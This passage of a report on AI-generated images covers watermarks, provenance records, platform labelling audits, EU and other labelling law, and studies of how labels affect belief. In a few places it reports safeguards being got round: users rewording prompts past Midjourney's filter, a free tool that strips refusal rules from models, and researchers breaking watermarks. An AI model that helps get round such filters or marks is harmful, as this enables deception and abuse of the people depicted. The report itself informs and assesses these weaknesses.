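A watermark is in the pixels, so it remains when a website strips the data attached to a file. The best-known system is Google's SynthID, which Google has described as two neural networks trained together. One makes changes to a picture that are too small to see, and the other learns to recognise them. Developers of such systems usually damage the training pictures after the first network has changed them and before the second examines them, for example by compressing or cropping them, so that the networks learn to use changes that survive.

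The software classifies a picture as marked if the number of hidden values that match the watermark reaches a threshold. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this threshold is difficult to set. Suppose a watermark consists of 64 hidden values, each either 0 or 1. In an unmarked picture, each reading has a 50% chance of matching, so about 32 will match. In a heavily compressed marked picture, if each reading is still right 80% of the time, about 51 will match.

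| Matches required (of 64) | Damaged marked pictures that the software misses | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1% | about 18,000 |
| 48 | 13% | about 390 |
| 52 | 52% | about 2 |

A large platform may receive millions of genuine photographs a day, so it has good reason to set a strict threshold, even though it will miss many damaged marks. A newsroom examining one suspicious picture might prefer a looser threshold. Readings can also vary when a damaged mark lies close to the threshold, which could explain SynthID's conflicting results for the White House's altered arrest photograph.

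Watermarks can also help to recover lost provenance records. The hidden values may act as a reference number for a copy of the record in an online database, which software can find even after a website has stripped the original record from the image. IPTC recommends storing a small version of the picture in the database too, so that someone can compare it with the image being checked if a false match brings up the wrong record.

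Publishing a watermarking method would make the mark easy to remove. IPTC therefore thinks good watermarks have to remain proprietary, so outsiders depend on each company for a tool to read its marks. Adobe has published its TrustMark system, but IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss.

### What survives compression, cropping and screenshots

Provenance records hold up badly because screenshots, most uploads and many format conversions remove them. Watermarks hold up better, but the published measurements are patchy.

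For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded generated images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026, then downloaded what they could and tested the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. This is encouraging for SynthID, which both companies use, because platforms usually compress what people upload. But at most five of the test files carried a SynthID mark, and the researchers did not test crops or screenshots.

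In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria tested cropping on a different watermark, Stable Signature. After cutting away nine-tenths of each picture, they could still identify more than 90% of marked images, with fewer than one false alarm per million unmarked images. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show how well SynthID would do, because each company's watermark differs. IPTC says watermarks can be designed to survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots, but gives no rates.

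Deliberate attacks are more serious than ordinary wear. Ananda Kumar cites researchers at the University of Maryland who broke every AI watermarking system they tested. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors for thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is a photograph.

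An attacker can also add a mark to a genuine photograph so that software reports it as AI-made. Anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence could do this, and the forged mark would look more convincing than a denial alone. The photograph of Ro Khanna watching football showed how readily people treat an AI mark as proof of a fake, even when the mark comes from a harmless edit.

### Who has adopted these systems

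Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA records, the M11-P, in October 2023. Nikon and Sony have since added them to some models, while Canon offers its system on two cameras specifically for news organisations. Google (2025) built C2PA records into the camera of its Pixel 10 phone, and Samsung adds them to AI-edited pictures on the Galaxy S25. Apple's Reference Image is still not part of the C2PA standard.

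Google, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft add C2PA records to the images their AI tools generate. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined files from ten popular AI tools and found C2PA records in files from six of them and SynthID marks in files from three (Google's Gemini, OpenAI and Runway). Luma's files had only a visible mark, which anyone can crop out, as Ian Weber did with his picture of Maduro. Meta AI's files had a simple metadata tag but no C2PA record, although Meta sits on the standard's steering committee. Snapchat also uses a visible mark, a small ghost icon on images made with its AI, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

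### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

A mark does little for ordinary viewers unless the site where they see the picture reads it and displays a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, say they detect AI content by looking for such signals. Audits show that platforms often miss these signals.

In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled only 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. On 21 September Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with the ten tools, posted them, and checked each post for a label after 24 hours. The table gives the share of AI items that each platform labelled in the two tests from 2026.

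| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

The tests used different tools, and the second was small, so Instagram's rise may partly reflect which files the researchers uploaded. Still, the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads in the September test, even though 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. All four platforms labelled every file from Gemini. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried C2PA records, which TikTok says it reads. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok was joining its steering committee.

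Even an accurate label can be hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the description, which takes a click or two to open. Of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram, 60% were directly visible.

These tests used unaltered files from known generators, so they show how platforms perform under good conditions. To study more realistic conditions, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 examined posts found through such searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which carried a platform's label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only pictures with clear signs of fabrication, so they probably missed some of the best fakes, and 43 posts are too few to rank the platforms.

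Platforms can also label genuine work as AI-made. Of the platforms in the *Governance of AI-Generated Content* study, only Pinterest and Vimeo allowed appeals against such mistakes. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system has applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

### Generators that mark nothing

Some developers release their image generators for anyone to download and run. In October 2026 the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, which can generate and edit detailed pictures on an ordinary gaming computer, according to gen-ai.news. When a model runs on someone's own machine, no company can screen the request or the picture. Even if the published program adds a watermark, a user with some technical skill may be able to remove that step.

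*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) counts generators that leave no mark among the main weaknesses of provenance systems. People who want to deceive have an obvious reason to choose one. One of the SalamPix pictures from Iran carried traces of Flux 2, an earlier Black Forest Labs generator, though nobody has shown that the picture's maker chose it to avoid a watermark.

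Marking works mainly against careless or indifferent users, who make most of the AI pictures on social media. It still helps, because viewers and newsrooms can then spend their time on the unmarked pictures. But as marking spreads, an unmarked fake may seem more believable, because people will come to expect AI pictures to carry labels. Signed records made at capture are more useful against a determined forger, who can easily make a picture without a watermark but will find it much harder to get a valid signature from a camera.

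### Photographers at risk and photographers left out

A record of when, where and with what device a photograph was taken can endanger someone who photographs police violence. Apple gives this as one reason for rejecting C2PA, whose records can tie a picture to a particular device or person. C2PA lets people delete sensitive details and does not require a name. But Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He suggests that photographers prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the picture in its own name.

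In Apple's design, every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Apple can also revoke fraudulent images without naming the photographer. According to InfoQ, developers objected that this anonymity depends on trusting Apple's servers. Apple can revoke every image from a sensor whose pictures look suspicious, so an error in its fraud check could discredit a photographer's genuine images all at once.

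Privacy also matters to people who generate images. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes that each generated image carry hidden information identifying the user, which investigators could read if the image is misused. This could help a school find out who made a sexual image of a pupil, but it could also help a government find someone who had mocked its president.

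Signing pictures on a Sony camera requires a supported model and a licence that costs $24.99 a year. Camera Verify allows one free report a month after an initial bonus, and its basic paid plan costs $7.99 a month. Most bystanders who record a shooting have neither such a camera nor an iPhone 18 Pro.

For now this hardly matters, because so few genuine photographs carry a record that its absence reveals almost nothing. If fakes never carry a valid record, and s is the share of genuine photographs that do, then

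odds that an unsigned picture is genuine = (1 − s) × odds before checking

Suppose that nine out of ten pictures of an event are genuine and that no fake carries a provenance record. If 5% of the genuine pictures carry one, a picture without a record is still 89.5% likely to be genuine. If 90% do, the likelihood falls to 47%, and people could doubt a bystander's genuine picture because it was taken on an old phone that doesn't add records.

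IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to warn people that a picture might not be trustworthy. That would be reasonable for pictures from large news agencies, which can buy the equipment. Applied to everyone, it would burden people with cheap phones, who in many countries most need others to believe their pictures. Gregory's colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy photographs about fifteen years ago because people were falsely calling real footage from places like Syria fake. Treating every unsigned picture as doubtful would give such accusers a new argument.

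### What generators refuse to draw

Companies that run image generators as online services can also reject a request before making an image. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did not allow realistic pictures of public figures. According to Ananda Kumar, OpenAI loosened this rule in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Users could then request pictures of real politicians and celebrities, unless the person had opted out. OpenAI described the change as moving away from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real harm.

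The looser rule, which lets people opt out of being depicted, allows political satire and many harmless illustrations that a total ban would block along with deceptive pictures. But the person depicted has to know that the opt-out exists and make the same request to every company. Small failure rates also matter at this scale. More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the week after OpenAI opened the tool to all ChatGPT users. If one image in 100,000 had broken the rules and got through, that would have been more than 7,000 images.

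Google's rules did not stop Weber's request in January 2026, although the request named Maduro. In the same month, after protests in several countries, X said that it had blocked its built-in chatbot, Grok, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Users had been making sexualised pictures of real women from ordinary photographs. The EU's ban on systems that make such pictures, in force since 2 December, gives other companies a reason to do the same as X.

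Filters also make mistakes. Dang and colleagues note that the first safety filter for Stable Diffusion blocked sexual content but ignored violence, and that users got past Midjourney's stricter filter by slightly changing their wording. Their own filter for educational use judged 82% of requests correctly, but 88% of the text they collected was harmless. If the test had the same mix, a filter that let everything through would have scored 88%.

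Openly released models are again the hardest to safeguard. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, reports that AI models stripped of their safeguards by one free tool have been downloaded more than 13 million times. That count is not specific to image generators, and Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells image authentication. Still, the count suggests that many people want models without refusal rules.

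Refusals work best when the image itself is harmful, such as a sexual image of a real person, because the service can often recognise the problem from the request and the uploaded photograph. Fabricated evidence is much harder to block. Luo and colleagues got ChatGPT to reverse the results in images from published studies, but a lecturer might make the same request to teach students how to spot fraud. Similarly, a fake dent added to a photo of an undamaged bumper is harmless until someone sends the image to an insurer, which happens after the service has generated it.

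## What must be labelled by law, and do labels work?

Online services can block some image requests, but most requests are harmless, and the resulting images soon circulate with no sign of their origin. EU law has therefore required marks and labels on many of these images since 2 August 2026.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets two labelling duties. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally, must openly tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The European Commission explained both duties in guidelines of 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but authorities will probably follow them until the Court rules.

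### Marks for software

A provider may use a watermark, a signed provenance record or a combination of methods. It must also let the public check for the mark and get a result that an ordinary person can understand, so a watermark that only its maker can read would break the rule. Companies may offer their own checking tools for now, but the Commission wants that to end once a shared tool can read every provider's marks.

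The marks should survive both ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, but the Act requires this only as far as it is technically feasible, and providers may take cost and accepted practice into account. Researchers have broken most of the watermarks they have attacked, so nearly every provider would be in breach if the requirement were read strictly.

Generators already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period is now over. Generators that are given away must also mark their output. However, the Commission distinguishes a complete AI system from a component such as a bare model, and the requirement applies only to the system. A company could therefore publish a model that leaves no watermark, and whoever builds a service from it would have to add the marking.

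Routine editing needs no mark. The Commission's examples include minor cropping, small colour corrections, blurring faces and removing dust spots. Adobe says that the law obliges it to add the AI labels in Photoshop 2027, but on the Commission's reading a photographer who only removes dust needs no mark. However, one generative tool may erase both dust and bystanders, and it is simpler for a software company to mark everything than to work out which was erased.

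The list also includes "sharpening for enhanced clarity". But the exception covers only edits that leave a picture's meaning unchanged, so the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti's shooting would need a mark, even though the same command is harmless on a holiday photograph.

### The four tests for a deepfake

Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI. It must look or sound like an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and it must give people the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. The Commission divides this definition into four tests, and a picture has to meet all four.

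The picture must resemble its subject to an appreciable degree. It doesn't have to be an exact likeness, and distinctive features count heavily.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission reads broadly to include any person or thing that could plausibly exist or have existed. This matters for Hannelore Kaufmann, the invented Auschwitz victim on a tricycle, because a 13-year-old from Berlin could have had that name and fate. Dragons and elephants driving cars do not count if they have no potential to mislead.

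A company facing a fine could challenge this reading, because in ordinary language an invented girl is not an existing person. The Commission answers that the rule is meant to prevent deception, and a plausible invention can deceive people as effectively as a picture of a real person. In many cases the argument would not matter because the image also resembles a real place, as a generated picture of Hannelore at Auschwitz does.

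The test for subject type excludes very little. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" covers all realistic scenes, including historical ones.

Finally, the picture must falsely appear authentic or truthful to its likely audience, whatever its maker intended. A photorealistic image is more likely to qualify, but realism alone is not decisive. The Commission's examples include the following.

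| Picture or video | Deepfake? | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Two real footballers in an AI-altered scene near what looks like a stadium | Yes | Ordinary |
| Advertisement in which AI makes a product look better than it is | Yes | Ordinary |
| Real car in front of a generated landscape, with the car itself shown accurately | No | None |
| Realistic Holocaust scenes on public social media | Yes | Ordinary |
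| AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event | No | None |
| Politician in an invented scene that clearly mocks his policies | Yes | Lighter |
| Film with a digital copy of a dead actor | Yes | Lighter |

Small changes to a real picture usually do not make it a deepfake. Someone who removes a passer-by from the background of an ordinary photograph may not have to label it. The Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial AI editing of the background, beyond normal editorial practice, can affect whether viewers are right to trust the picture. For example, removing a passer-by from a photograph of a demonstration may remove a witness or a police officer.

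Judging by the examples, a history teacher who shows a class a photorealistic AI-generated scene of 1944 would seem to have to label it visibly, because a school uses AI professionally. A cartoon of the same scene would probably need no label, so using one is a practical way to avoid the problem.

### Who has to label, and how

People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label the results, even if they post deepfakes on social media. The Commission's other examples of personal use are a family Christmas card and a student's homework. The provider of the AI system still has to mark the file.

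However, anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so the rule covers Facebook pages that earn advertising revenue from invented concentration camp scenes. The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU who can foresee that people in the EU will see their deepfakes, as anyone posting them on the open internet can. It would be hard to collect a fine from a page operator in Pakistan, though.

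An organisation is responsible for its staff and freelancers, so a photographer who alters a picture on a newspaper's instructions is not a separate deployer. A newspaper that only republishes a fake from an agency isn't a deployer either, so Der Spiegel and Deutsche Welle would have had no duty under Article 50 to label the SalamPix pictures from Iran. Online platforms have no such duty either. However, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate, and it lists prominent labels for deceptive images as one way to do this. That law covers fakes made with any tool, including old-fashioned photo editing.

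Viewers must be able to see the deployer's label when they first see the picture, without special software. The provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a notice buried in a menu or in terms of use.

Makers of artistic, satirical and fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A film, for example, need not carry a caption across every shot. This lighter duty applies only if viewers can easily tell that they are looking at art, satire or fiction. The Commission gives the Holocaust scenes as an example of pictures that do not qualify, so a page that called them "artistic tributes" would still have to label them in the ordinary way.

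News organisations have an exception from labelling for text but not for pictures. A newspaper may publish an AI-written summary of a council decision without a label if an editor has checked its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for it. A generated photograph of the council meeting needs a label even if an editor has approved it. The difference has a reasonable basis, because an editor can check every statement in the summary against the council's decision, but a generated picture is not a record of the meeting even after an editor has checked it.

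Pictures made before 2 August 2026 need no label. For text, the Commission looks at the date of publication, so an article written by AI in July and published in September needs one. Outsiders can rarely prove when a picture was made, so people can easily avoid labelling it by claiming that it was made before 2 August.

Companies that breach the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected may complain to them. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. In the September sample of social media posts described earlier, only 14 of 43 deepfakes carried a platform's label, but some of the others probably came from private users,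 who are not required to label them.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and has one part for providers and another for deployers. Signing it is the easiest way to show compliance, because authorities will then mainly check whether a company keeps its commitments. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

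Providers who sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer the public a way of detecting them, and to test both before they launch a generator. The code also encourages them to let users attach a visible label directly (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers promise to put a label or icon where people will notice it. The label should be part of the picture itself unless the website can display it on top. A label that is part of the picture stays with it when people repost it, unless somebody crops it out. A task force is to develop a common EU icon.

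By 18 November the European Commission had counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marks and 219 the part on labels, so 56 had signed both. The providers that signed include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, whose downloadable generators are among the hardest to control. Getty Images signed both parts. The Lithuanian news site 15min and several Greek news sites signed the part on labels.

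Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe and the company behind Grok are not on the list, but they still have to obey the Act. They may also mark their images anyway. Adobe, for example, has long supported C2PA records.

### China, India and California

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. According to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, the Chinese rules require both visible and hidden labels, and penalise people who remove labels or wrongly label human-made work as AI-generated. Platforms check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a picture is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request.

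India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require prominent labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video, with an exemption for routine editing. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, but the government dropped that requirement.

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act, amended in October 2025, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must add hidden marks, offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

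| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who adds the hidden mark | Providers | Services that generate content | Services that generate content, where technically feasible | Large providers |
| Who adds the visible label | Professional users, on deepfakes | Services and platforms | Services and large platforms, on realistic content | The user, if she chooses |
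| Private people who post | No duty | Must declare AI content | Must declare AI content on large platforms | No duty |
| Platforms | No duty under the AI Act | Must check for marks and show labels | Must check users' declarations and show labels | Must show the provenance data they find, from January 2027 |

Ian Weber's picture of Maduro's arrest shows the main difference. If he made it as a private person, EU law would not require him to label it even today, although Google would have to mark the file. China or India would have required him to declare it when he posted it. However, a declaration rule works only if people are honest, and it also applies to private individuals who mock those in power. The EU protects such people by limiting the duty to professionals, but this also exempts the kind of user who made one of the year's best-known fakes.

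China's penalty for false AI labels also has no equivalent in Article 50. It could in principle protect a photographer whose genuine picture someone has labelled as AI-generated, but much depends on who decides which labels are false, and a government that wants to hide evidence of its own conduct is unlikely to decide fairly.

### Do labels reduce belief?

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real events in genuine photographs, and six were AI-made or AI-altered fakes that had circulated online. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on three of the six fakes, and a third saw "Misleading" instead. The researchers asked whether the event in each picture had really happened, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

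Both labels lowered belief in the fakes by a little over 0.09 points, a modest effect of about nine steps on a scale of a hundred. An earlier American experiment, in December 2023, also tested labels on misleading AI-generated images. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and the range in which the true effect probably lies.

| Label | Country | Change in belief | Probable range |
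|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | United States | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "Manipulated" | United States | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| "AI-generated" | Germany | −0.27 | −0.42 to −0.13 |
| "Misleading" | Germany | −0.28 | −0.39 to −0.17 |

The "AI-generated" label seems to have worked better in Germany, but the ranges overlap, and the studies took place at different times and in different countries and used different pictures. People may also have become warier of AI between 2023 and 2025.

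*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect among 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated with AI-generated images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they were not, a difference of about three claims in 100. The rejection rate was high even without labels, perhaps because the researchers had asked participants to look for false claims. On a real feed, labels could help more because more people might believe an unlabelled story, but fewer people might notice the labels.

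Labels seem to have little effect on whether people share a picture. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs against no label with 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to recognise content as AI-made, but did not significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent to its 105 participants but did not change their engagement.

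This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a fake from spreading, but less of a problem for an honest illustrator, who can label a picture without losing her audience.

### True stories with AI pictures

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether labels help people judge claims or merely make them suspicious. Each participant saw six posts of each of four kinds, which paired an AI-generated or human-made image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on every AI-generated image, and in a third group one in three labels was wrong.

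Labels made people more likely to reject true claims that came with AI-generated images and to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the story was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true.

Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without them. Their d′, the measure of skill described earlier, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is the difference between being right about 59% and 58% of the time. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that labels fail to improve judgment than that they damage it.

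The test of true stories is also somewhat artificial. Fact-checking sites had too few true stories with AI-generated images, so the researchers took false posts and rewrote their captions to make them true. Few news organisations currently illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, and readers who know that have some reason to be suspicious when they see one.

Labels also reduce trust in text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rated a news article as less accurate when it carried an AI label. The study used a random sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the paid volunteers in most of these studies. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people trusted labelled headlines less, even if the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed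 that AI had written the whole article.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on science posts with 433 people. According to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), the labels made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. The result for false posts contradicts the studies of images, in which labels always lowered belief in false AI content. The difference may arise because Lin and Zhang's posts were text, and some readers may regard a machine as a neutral source of scientific facts, which would not make a picture of a riot more credible.

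A publisher may care more about its reputation than about whether readers believe one story. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. The photograph appeared with or without a credit, and the AI-generated image with or without a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average. Many readers could not remember afterwards where the picture had come from, so neither the credit nor the label can have been very memorable.

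### Unlabelled fakes

Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Psychologists found something similar with fact-checking warnings on headlines and called it the implied truth effect. Once readers see warnings on some stories, they may assume that somebody has checked the rest.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen a label on another post believed unlabelled pictures slightly more, by 0.019 points, a fifth of the direct effect. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of this side effect is welcome, because the real photographs showed events that had happened.

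These figures allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more good than harm. Let L be the share of fakes that carry a label. Using the larger, overall figure for the side effect, the average change in belief in fakes is

−0.094 · L + 0.019 · (1 − L)

The average change in belief in fakes is zero when L, the share of fakes that platforms label, is about 17%. Belief rises on average if platforms label fewer than that and falls if they label more. If they labelled about a third, as with 14 of 43 deepfakes, belief would fall by 0.018 points. At 61%, the share of test uploads that platforms labelled in September, it would fall by 0.05 points. The estimate assumes that labelled and unlabelled fakes reach equally many people. If a few unlabelled fakes get most of the views, average belief could rise instead.

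It also leaves out old photographs with new captions, such as the 2003 picture of Saddam Hussein's capture that people shared as a picture of Maduro's. These will never carry an AI label, and they are the kind of false post that gained credibility in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment.

In that experiment, people kept relying on labels even when a third of them were wrong. They were also poor at noticing errors. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had seen AI-generated images without a label, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. The question may have prompted these answers, but they still show how readily people believe that a labelling system is unreliable.

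Even so, 76% wanted such labels on real platforms and only 14% opposed them. The researchers also held discussions with 18 people in five small groups. Many welcomed labels but worried that platforms would apply them selectively, and said they would lose trust if they found mistakes.

Most participants in both large studies were young. The average age in Pawelczyk and colleagues' sample was 31, and more than half of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants were under 35. Older people are worse at recognising AI-generated portraits, so they might benefit more from a label, but these studies can't show whether they do.

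### Why the wording matters

A label's wording can change what it implies. In a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, people understood "AI-generated" to describe how something was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone meant to mislead them. Labelling an honest illustrator's work "manipulated" would therefore be unfair, even if that word is better at reducing belief.

Meta first labelled pictures "Made with AI", but photographers complained that the words appeared on their real photographs. Meta then changed the label to "AI info", which opens further details when a user taps it. The new wording wrongly describes fewer real photographs as AI-made, but it gives viewers very little information unless they tap.

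The reason given for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to a generated news image if the label explained that it protected someone's privacy than if the label said that it saved money or only disclosed the use of AI. Even with the privacy explanation, readers trusted the organisation that published the image less than when it used photographs. Amnesty's Norwegian branch could have put such an explanation on its generated pictures of Colombian protesters, whose faces it had good reason to hide.

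### Should a label describe the method or the deception?

A label can describe how a picture was made ("AI-generated") or warn that it misleads ("false" or "misleading"). According to *Unspectacular Feed*, both kinds reduce belief in misleading posts, but a label about AI alone has little effect on people's intention to engage with a post. Warnings, alone or combined with an AI label, work better against sharing. Warnings also cover fakes made without AI and do not mark truthful AI-generated illustrations.

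The German experiment found no difference between the two labels, but the "Misleading" label was really a combined one, because its small print said that the post contained AI-generated media and might be misleading. The experiment also measured belief, not sharing.

One advantage of labels about how a picture was made is that software can add them. A platform can read a watermark or provenance record in a fraction of a second, on millions of pictures a day, without knowing anything about the events shown. Somebody has to find out what happened before calling a picture misleading, which takes hours or days and is sometimes impossible. By then most people who will see the picture have seen it. People also disagree about what is misleading, and a platform or ministry that decides for everyone can abuse that power. But whether a picture matches the original photograph is a question of fact,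 even if its publisher calls it a meme, as the White House did with its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Knowing how an image was made has uses beyond preventing deception. An illustrator deciding whether to buy a picture, or a teacher marking a portfolio, may want to know whether AI made the work, even if it misleads nobody.

People misread labels that describe how a picture was made. They use them to decide whether a story is true, and in the experiments they both doubted true stories and believed false ones. Supporters can reply that viewers will learn what the labels mean, as they learned that a film rating describes content and not quality. That may happen as AI illustrations become ordinary, but nobody has followed the same viewers for long enough to know.

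Article 50 mixes the two approaches. The fourth test is whether a picture could mislead, but the deployer only has to disclose that AI made or changed it. Viewers therefore don't learn that the picture could mislead, which would be more informative. Deployers may say more, and newspapers usually know more. For a picture like Weber's, the label "AI-generated illustration. The arrest took place, but no photograph of it exists" would have told people what was true and what was invented.

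Platforms cannot write such captions for millions of posts, but software could immediately label how each picture was made. Fact-checkers could then add warnings to the few pictures that spread widely and turn out to be false, whether or not AI made them. The implied truth effect would remain, since most false pictures would never get a warning. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying genuine material as well, and mention YouTube's notice that a video was "captured with a camera". Certification could reduce the guesswork about unlabelled pictures, but it would again favour people who own a camera that signs its files.
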